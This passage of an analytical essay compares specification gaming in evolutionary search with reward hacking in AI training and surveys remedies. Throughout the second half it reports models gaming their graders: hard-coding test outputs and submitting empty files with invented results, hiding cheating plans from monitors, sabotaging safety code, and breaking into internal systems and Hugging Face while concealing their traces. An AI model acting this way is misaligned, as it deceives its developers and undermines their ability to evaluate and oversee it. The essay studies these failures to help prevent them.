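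| Ofria's organisms | No rise in replication rate | Replication rate in a separate test | Organisms that stopped replicating during the test | Test |
| Avida's step counter | Following food trails | New trail cells, less steps off the trail | A counter that fitted two particular trails | Test |
| Picbreeder's car | Pictures people like | Visitors' choices | A car bred from an alien face | None |
| Elbow-walking robot | Fast gaits of many kinds | Simulated speed | A gait that never used the feet | None |
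| POET's walker | Crossing varied courses | Forward progress without falling | A standing gait that replaced a crouching one | None |
| GenProg's sorter | A working sorting program | Output in order | A program that returned an empty list | Test |
| AlphaEvolve's integral | A function with a high true score | Numerical estimates of two integrals | Irregular functions with impossible scores | Test |
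| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Fewer multiplications | Number of multiplications in an exact method | A method with 48 | None |

Nine of the 17 cases have a clear gap, not counting Thompson's, where the answer depends on what the circuit is for. The gap came at least partly from the fitness function in three of the nine, and from a simulator or test in the other six. In most of the nine, the request was reasonable and the fault lay in how someone checked the result, so they only loosely fit Lehman and colleagues' comparison to stories about a genie who grants a request to the letter.

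### The survey's four categories

Lehman and colleagues sort their stories into four groups. In the first, misspecified fitness functions, the score rewards something other than what the researcher wanted. In the second, unintended debugging, the results exploit bugs in software or hardware. The third group contains legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and the fourth contains results that resemble something in nature.

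The first group is broader than its name. It includes GenProg's empty list and Ofria's organisms, where the tests were at fault, and Gagné's 20-metre lens, where the requirements were incomplete. It also includes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which William Punch ran with a group of physicists. Their energy model allowed the search to put every atom on the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next run produced a result that violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Feldt's aircraft-braking overflow seems very similar, since a physical model also failed in an extreme case, but the survey lists it under debugging.

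In another case from the first group, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best ones had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what it had done last. Randomising the order solved the problem.

The fourth group overlaps with the others, because a result can resemble nature whether or not the score was sound. It includes Tierra's parasites and one of Krcah's swimmers, which had a small, useless fin on its back. Mutations in Krcah's system could shrink a body part but never delete it. The fin had been a large block early in the creature's ancestry and, much like a vestigial organ, had shrunk to the smallest allowed size and moved out of the way.

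For their survey, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. The stories come from more than 50 researchers and involve robots, circuits, lenses, program repair and video games, so they are good evidence that such surprises happen in many kinds of system, but not of how often they happen. Nobody counted the uneventful runs, and the contributors were reporting their own surprise, in some cases decades later. Lehman and colleagues call a mismatch between intended and actual selection probably the field's most common surprise, but they are judging from experience. They propose measuring the rate by questioning practitioners systematically.

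The ordinary literature has the opposite bias. Researchers usually fix an exploit and publish only the final experiment, so most exploits never appear in print. Counts are available for a few experiments. Half of Layzell's 20 runs produced a working oscillator, one of Grabowski's 50 populations evolved the step counter, and every AlphaEvolve run on the integral problem eventually produced an exploit. These rates depend so much on the set-up that a single figure for all evolutionary search would mean little.

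### Why selection finds rare exploits

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains an exploit, and each test draws a new candidate independently. The chance of meeting at least one exploit in n tests is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

| Tests | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

An engineer who tries a hundred designs by hand will probably never see this exploit. One of Sims's runs, with up to 30,000 tests, would probably find it, and Thompson's run of about 250,000 tests almost certainly would.

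A search can find bugs that people have missed for decades. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The search found a way to finish the first level so that the game kept awarding points instead of moving on. This exploit raised the best score by such methods from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

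Selection then has to keep the exploit and copy it. In Sims's runs, the best 60 of 300 creatures survived each generation, so each survivor and its offspring filled an average of five places in the next one. If every copy of a top-scoring exploit multiplies at that rate, one copy becomes 5, then 25, then 125. That is more than enough to fill all 60 surviving places, so the whole population has the exploit by the fourth generation, early in runs that lasted 50 to 100 generations.

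Both calculations are simplified. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and real candidates are not independent, because offspring resemble their parents. A search may test one region heavily and never reach another, and no number of tests will find an exploit that the encoding cannot represent. But selection can build some exploits gradually. A creature that falls slightly further scores slightly higher, so a search can reach extreme versions that random sampling would almost never produce. The takeover calculation assumes perfect copies and reliable scores. In practice, mutation and crossover spoil some copies, though Sims also gave higher scorers more offspring than the average survivor, which would speed up the takeover.

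Exploits are also often easier to reach than real solutions. Feldt expected braking software to take many generations to evolve, and he became suspicious when nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. In a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games with a trick that took much less skill than playing well. It only had to produce one very large number to place its move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

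### Solutions that take up more of the search space

When two kinds of solution both work, a search may favour the kind that more genotypes produce. Random changes are more likely to produce it, and mutated copies of it are more likely to be solutions of the same kind.

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) describe a possible example in *Embodied Evolution*. They put eight small two-wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. No central computer ran the search. Each robot broadcast mutated copies of its own settings to robots within a few centimetres, and did so more often if it had recently reached the lamp. Less successful robots were more likely to accept these copies. The settings were four weights in the robot's controller, each a whole number from −8 to 7, which gives 16⁴, or 65,536, possible combinations.

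For comparison, the researchers hand-designed a controller that turned toward the brighter side. Many of the evolved robots instead kept turning in one direction and changed the width of their loops according to the light. By the end of the runs, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often than those with the hand-designed controller, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

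Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, say that analysis showed that spinning occupies an extremely large part of the search space. In the 2002 paper, Watson and colleagues wrote more cautiously that looping "may" take up more of the space, which was one of several explanations they had not yet tested. Looping robots could also use faster motor speeds, and they may have coped better with walls, other robots and differences in hardware.

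A count of the settings gives the idea some support, because it suggests why random changes would produce looping more easily than steering. The network's only varying input was which side was brighter, so each setting produces one fixed movement for each of the two cases. If the faster wheel determines the direction of the turn, about 70 percent of settings turn the robot the same way in both cases, and only about 10 percent turn it towards the brighter side in both. Many robots in the larger group would never reach the lamp, so the count does not show how common successful looping is.

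Selection can also favour genotypes that mutation is less likely to damage. In early genetic programming, evolved programs filled up with code that did nothing. A mutation or crossover in this code does no harm, so a program with plenty of it has more offspring that work as well as it does. Programs grew until they greatly slowed the search, even though nobody had rewarded length. In another experiment, digital organisms could evolve their own mutation rate, and selection drove it to zero. This protected their offspring in the short run but prevented any further adaptation.

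### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the popular version, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin's 1996 rewording, which Marilyn Strathern made well known the following year.

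In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the law covers. Two of them require only selection pressure, and they give evolution as an example of it.

The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which a score M is the sum of true quality G and random noise N. High scorers tend to be both good and lucky. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then

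$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}\,m$$

where σ_G and σ_N are their standard deviations. If the two vary equally, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is really only about 2 points better. The lucky transfers in the original POET are probably an example. Regressional Goodhart doesn't involve an exploit, and choosing the highest scorer still helps, though by less than the scores suggest.

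Extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes candidates into a region where the score no longer tracks the goal, fits the famous cases better. Among short bodies, the height of the centre of gravity is a good indicator of jumping ability, but among very tall ones it mostly reflects their size. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute some of these failures to a measure that was too simple and others to a change of regime. Feldt's overflow was a failure of the second kind, like their example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

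*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between the two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. A designer who checks the score on ordinary candidates may find nothing wrong.

The other two variants fit these cases less well. In causal Goodhart, whoever uses the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who changes students' marks. The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files also broke the link between its score and the goal, but the intervention came from the program under test. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. Ofria's organisms come closest, because his test and the competition in the main population selected in opposite directions, but the organisms had no goals.

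The harm from a bad measure also depends on the size of its rare errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal (the tail of the gap's distribution).

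The one-in-10,000 exploit can illustrate the strong form if we assume that it earns an enormous score but is useless, while every other candidate's score matches its quality. After 100 tests, there is a 99 percent chance that the winner is a genuine solution. After 100,000 tests, the winner is almost certainly the exploit, so the longer search produces a worse result even though its score is higher.

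### Can an evolutionary algorithm be creative?

Lehman and colleagues adopt the standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be original and effective. The ST5 antenna qualifies because it had an unfamiliar shape and worked in space. Krcah's towers were effective only at raising their score. Lehman and colleagues point out that people call lawyers creative for finding loopholes. Those loopholes are useful to the client, however, while the towers were no use to anyone who wanted a jumping creature. Most exploits therefore fail the definition unless the score counts as the purpose.

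The designer of an evolutionary system contributes to its inventions by choosing the encoding and the score, but evolution can still produce features that the score does not mention. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He wrote a system that rewarded a flat top, stability under a load and low weight, and it evolved several kinds of table, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. Someone built one of the designs, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. Bentley deserves credit for the idea of a table, because his rewards come close to defining one, but they did not mention legs or a heavy base.

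His evolved dance music is a weaker case. The fitness score measured how closely the music resembled number-one hits, and a musician chose and combined the eight-bar results before professional production.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) answer a similar objection about generative AI in *Creativity Reconsidered*. They argue that programmers and users often cannot foresee what a system will produce, so its products cannot simply express their intentions. This applies well to Layzell, who did not plan to build a radio. But failing to foresee a result doesn't make the process creative, because nobody foresees the roll of a die either. It seems more useful to ask how much of a design someone could have worked out from the encoding and the score. For the ST5 antenna, that would not include the bends.

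Another objection is that evolution has no intentions. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful, original picture. He says this person was not creative, because the picture was pure luck. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes likewise say that a creative product must come from the right kind of process. They argue partly that calling people creative praises them, and that praise makes sense only for someone responsible for what they did.

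Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, argue that a process need not be intentional to be creative. They point out that even if mutation is random, selection is not, because it favours variants that suit their surroundings. Later changes build on those variants, which does not happen with spilled paint. Evolution also combines existing traits, explores possibilities and sometimes opens up new ones, matching three kinds of creativity that philosopher Margaret Boden identified in people. Currie and Turner accept that it makes no sense to praise evolution, but they think its products can still deserve the surprise and appreciation we give creative work.

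They also argue that a process is creative if it produces things worth engaging with aesthetically. They recognise the worry that this would make far too many processes creative, since almost anything can be worth close attention. The argument also suits dinosaur horns, their main example, better than a sorting program or a matrix method, whose value is mostly practical.

Currie and Turner prefer a single concept of creativity but allow that there could be two, one for agents and one for processes without intentions. Having two concepts would settle much of the dispute about evolutionary algorithms. Gaut would be right that the algorithms don't deserve the praise we give a person, but the antenna could still be a creative product.

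Pearson and colleagues instead treat creativity as an ability. A system is creative if its organisation lets it repeatedly produce new, valuable and surprising things without relying on pure chance. Intentions are good evidence of this ability in people, but other evidence will do, including a record of repeated success. By this standard, Koza's many circuits are stronger evidence of creativity than a single striking result like Thompson's.

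This ability is specific to a particular set-up, however. The ST5 program could invent only wire antennas, and if its simulator had contained a serious error, it could have kept producing original antennas that didn't work. Whether a search can repeatedly produce something valuable therefore depends partly on the evaluator, so the program's designer has some share in the creativity even when the resulting design is a surprise.

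## What the cases imply for reward functions in AI training

The Freiburg team's evolution strategy found two ways to score on Q\*bert without playing it properly. One used the bug that keeps awarding points after the first level, although the network that found it failed to trigger it in 22 of 30 test games. In the other, the player waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to win back the lost life, so the player did this over and over. The jumping trick needed only the game's ordinary scoring, though retellings sometimes count it as a bug too.

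Reinforcement learning produced a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI wrote about in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, yet on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the boat among early exploits that simple algorithms found more or less by accident.

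### One equation for evolution and training

Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning. They treat a model's possible answers as the population, and a training step as a change in how common each answer is:

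$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The last term is zero for any trait visible in an answer's text, because that text doesn't change when the model changes.

Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, and two of them follow a hint from the user. A training step multiplies the probabilities of those two by 1.6 and 1, and those of the other two by 0.8 and 0.6. The covariance between the multiplier and following the hint is 0.15, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50 to 65 percent. This can happen even if the reward function has no term for hints. A trait can spread just because it tends to occur in answers that score well, which Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking.

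In one experiment, a small Qwen model with half a billion weights answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggestion, and was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Copying the suggestion was presumably the easiest way for a model this weak at arithmetic to earn rewards.

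The equation holds for any process that makes some answers more common and others less so. This suggests that the basic lesson applies to reinforcement learning as well as evolution, since in both, whatever accompanies a high score becomes more common, whether or not it was intended. But because the equation is so general, we can't use it to determine whether reinforcement learning finds the same exploits as evolution, or finds them as often.

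### What is different about a language model

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so rewarding it for cheating on a coding problem can change how it behaves in tasks unrelated to code. This could not happen with Krcah's towers, which had only one task. Developers also usually train one model, not a population. If they repair a training task midway and carry on, they keep a model that may already have learned to look for faults, whereas Sims could repair his simulator and start again from random genotypes.

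The outcome of training also depends on the starting point. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts what training will produce from how much a pattern of thought leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and how likely the pattern was before training. A random genotype contains no plan for deleting an answer file, but a language model has already been trained on text about software tests and cheating on them before it receives its first reward.

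A language model can also read the test it is scored by, whereas Ofria's organisms evolved a response to fixed test inputs without understanding anything. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and handed in an empty file with invented figures. This is much like GenProg's empty list, but R1-Zero got there by reasoning within a single attempt.

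### How often models exploit their tests

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published an account of cheating on AI evaluations in November 2025. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a written rule or understood the problem. In one example, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

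In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test cases and testing script in a folder the agents could edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents rarely hard-coded the expected outputs or altered the tests. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each did so in 0.7 percent of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1 percent. Claude Code wrote partial shortcuts much more often, in 20.7 percent of attempts. One shortcut solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all large ones.

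The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that rejected some valid answers. Codex hard-coded outputs on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the increase makes sense because a program that didn't hard-code outputs would often fail such tests.

Thaman's benchmark uses longer jobs, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, in a sandbox set up like common public tests. It has no deliberately added weaknesses. These are some of the exploit rates for the 13 models, which are now several generations old:

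| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero exploited the tasks far more often than V3 in all four task families. This is good evidence that the later training as a whole explains the difference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because all of the models' later training differed.

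Reward hacking becomes much more common when researchers plant an easy shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) did this in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. Rogero reports a similar 2025 result from the evaluation group METR. One model hacked in 80 percent of attempts both with and without the added line "Please do not cheat", and in 95 percent when the instruction was to use methods the designer probably intended.

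The newest models differ widely in how often they exploit the scoring. In a benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the high end of the range, with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because these models are close in age, a high rate can't be an unavoidable result of current training methods.

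### Do more capable models exploit more often?

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. The coding company Cursor reported that they generally do, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, whose tests no honest solution can pass, found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, found that more capable models hacked less. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more on one set of software tasks than any other public model METR had run on them.

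These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Greater ability makes a model better at finding exploits, but also better at doing the work, which leaves it less reason to cheat. On impossible tests, greater ability can only help a model cheat, while on a fixed set of solvable problems, the reduced need to cheat can matter more. Gabor and colleagues found less hacking in Anthropic's later reasoning models, but warned that these models might instead be hacking on tasks harder than the ones tested. Thaman's results support that warning. The harder versions of Thaman's tasks lengthened only the honest work and left the available exploits unchanged, and all 13 models cheated on them at least as often as on the standard versions.

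There is less doubt that the exploits have become more elaborate. Rogero describes a progression from simple exploits, such as the circling boat, to deliberate cheating and then to the cyberattacks of July 2026. In those attacks, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

### Repairing the score after each exploit

In the evolution cases, repairs usually worked, though not always at the first attempt. When Krcah changed the measure of jumping, evolution produced flipping poles instead of standing towers. The physicists working with Punch gave up after a second impossible result.

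Thaman tested the same remedy on trained AI models by protecting the scoring code, restricting which files agents could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate outputs. With these fairly simple changes, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. But the models didn't learn during these tests, so the experiment can't show what they would have found if training had continued to reward the remaining loopholes.

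Some evidence from training is less encouraging. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In early July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its models had taken control of an internal software system. The company removed their access, patched the faults and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face soon followed.

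Developers can also add an automatic monitor and penalise the cheating it detects. Like Ofria's separate test, this spares any cheating that goes undetected. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a small set of extra weights, which they remove after training. Removing these weights also prevented cheating that the monitor could not detect, presumably because both kinds came from the same learned tendency. They have tested this method only with small models and simple monitors.

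### Partial credit that cannot change the best policy

Layzell's amplitude bonus got his search started but also helped produce the radios. Reinforcement learning has had the same problem. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. Because moving away carried no penalty, it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on each approach.

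Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that rates how promising each state is. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

in addition to the ordinary reward. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt of T steps, almost everything cancels:

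$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Ng and his colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment.

For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, riding from 10 metres away to 6 metres away earns 4 points and riding back loses 4, so riding in a circle earns nothing overall. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat gained points for hitting a target and lost none when the target came back.

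This guarantee preserves only what the main reward already favours, so Krcah's towers would still have scored highest. This kind of bonus also helps only a learner that can give credit to individual steps. An evolutionary algorithm that adds up the score of each whole run would add the same constant to every candidate with the same starting state, leaving their ranking unchanged. Layzell's bonus worked because it changed which circuits scored higher.

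The same limit applies to much of language model training. Developers often give one score to a whole answer and compare it with other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus given equally to every answer cancels out. Scoring a program by the share of tests it passes changes the ranking, but Ng's theorem does not guarantee that this scoring is safe.

### Hidden tests

GenProg's auditors exposed its bad repairs with new tests, and hidden tests also reveal when AlphaEvolve-style coding agents have only fitted the visible ones. Gabor and colleagues checked how well this works by withholding up to ten test cases from each problem. Of six Claude Code programs that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, people judged two to be honest attempts. Three other Claude Code programs took a shortcut but passed all the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly chosen. An AI judge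 that read the code did much better than hidden tests, and combining the two helped only slightly more.

Hidden tests are still useful because they can deny a reward to any program that doesn't work, while a judge of intentions might reward an honest failure. But they may also make agents more likely to cheat. In Thaman's chains of linked tasks, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first one that the agent could not check for itself.

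A test also stops being hidden in practice if developers keep using its results to choose between models, because each choice selects for success on that test even if they never train a model on its questions.

### Varied conditions and the pull towards reward-seeking

Varying the conditions prevents a candidate from relying on any one of them. Jakobi randomly varied his simulations, and Thompson planned to use chips from different batches. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which AI agents trained on more varied tasks performed better on new ones.

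However, some strategies work under all the conditions. A model could learn to solve each kind of task, or to work out what the grader rewards and supply that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

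A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training on a task doubles the weight of every strategy that scores well on it, and each task has its own habit that starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. After 20 rounds on one task, both reward-seeking and that task's habit have doubled 20 times, so the habit still has 1,000 times the weight. If the developer instead spends two rounds on each of ten tasks, reward-seeking still doubles 20 times, but each habit doubles only twice. Reward-seeking then grows by 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as much as each habit, and ends up with about 260 times the weight of any one of them. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking likewise prevails from a very rare start if the tasks are varied enough.

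Jakobi's controllers could rely only on what stayed the same from trial to trial. If a developer varies the tasks, tools and wording but always attaches a grader, the grader stays the same, and a model could learn to rely on it.

Højmark and colleagues point out that adding tasks where what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants doesn't obviously solve the problem. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the same reward as a model that shares the developer's aims, so the reward doesn't favor either one.

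To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

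| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, while its choices between other authorities changed little. The late version had therefore probably not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

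The o3 study is still evidence from one company's training run, so the result may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project, but a failed replication on a well-documented model is a good reason not to assume that every run produces reward-seekers. Neither study tests whether variety in the training tasks was responsible, which would require training otherwise identical models on more and less varied tasks.

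Until then, developers should keep training tasks varied, because a model that has learned one narrow trick is also a failure. They could also vary how they grade those tasks, and measure reward-seeking during training instead of assuming from good scores that it is absent.

### Several measures at once

An exploit that works on one measure may fail on another. The ST5 score multiplied measures of reflection and gain, so an antenna could not easily make up for bad reflection with good gain. Similarly, all of Thaman's protections together cut exploits by 87.7 percent, while the most effective one cut them by 41.5 percent and the next best by 36.9 percent.

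OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence about its models: fixed evaluations, observation during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed evaluations can mislead because a model may recognise them. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although it had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though the rates were inaccurate.

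Another possible measure comes from inside the model. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment by the startup Goodfire in which models solved mathematical puzzles with access to a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe, a small program that detects signs of a concept in a model's internal activity, and says that this sharply reduced cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Once a probe affects the reward, it is also part of the evaluator, and a larger model might learn to cheat without triggering it. Keeping at least one measure out of training would help reveal such cheating.

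### Looking at what the model does

Krcah found the flipping poles by watching them, which a better score would not have given him a reason to do. AI agents are much harder to inspect, partly because they produce so much text. In OpenAI's internal incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*. They also spent days building a way to hide what they had done, in case a human scorer read their transcripts.

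In 2026 users easily noticed that several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced this to a reward, meant to train a "Nerdy" personality, that happened to favour mentions of such creatures. A subtle fault in a long program is much harder to notice. And when the reward is human approval, a learner can earn it by misleading the person who gives it. Rogero mentions a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which looked like success to the person watching.

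People inspecting an AI model can read its written reasoning, but Thompson and Layzell had no equivalent for their circuits. In Thaman's tests, models explicitly justified 72 percent of their exploits, often as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that reads this reasoning could catch many of these exploits, but it would have no such clue for the other 28 percent. Rogero cites work by OpenAI in which models that lost reward for openly planning to cheat learned to hide the plan and kept cheating. Reasoning therefore seems more useful for finding faults in the evaluator than as a basis for reward.

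### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so learning to cheat on one task can change its behaviour on others, a danger that Krcah's towers did not pose. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats were possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

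Their most successful remedy, which they call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. One plausible explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't involve disobedience or deceit, so rewarding it doesn't reinforce those traits. Rogero says that researchers poorly understand why the method works and that later research found gaps in the protection. Developers would also still need to repair the tasks to stop the cheating itself.

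Cheating may not always spread so far. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study by Richard Qi and others at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated readily, but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, much as the ordinary version did. It behaved worse only when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. As in Højmark's results, the bad behaviour seems to have been tied to grading rather than to the model's character as a whole. For ordinary conversations, this is less alarming than the 2025 result, but it is no less alarming for autonomous work, which often looks like a graded task.

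### Are exploits just bugs?

One could reasonably call all of this ordinary debugging. Sims fixed his collision code, Georgiev and colleagues replaced a leaky integral with an exact sum, and Thaman removed most exploits without making the tasks harder to complete. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent suggests that developers can also train a model to use exploits much less often.

This view is right about evaluators that can be made complete. A test that checks that a sorted list contains the original numbers in order leaves little to exploit. The view is less convincing for work that nobody can check so completely. Rogero cites the Qwen team's argument that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents become too capable for the programs that verify their work. The rate of cheating also has to be very low when agents act often. If an agent has 100 chances to cheat in a day and takes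 each with a probability of 0.8 percent, it has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

Debugging also depends on someone seeing the fault before it does much harm. Sims lost some computing time when his creatures flew into the air. OpenAI's models used the company's internal software system for more than two months before a crash revealed this.
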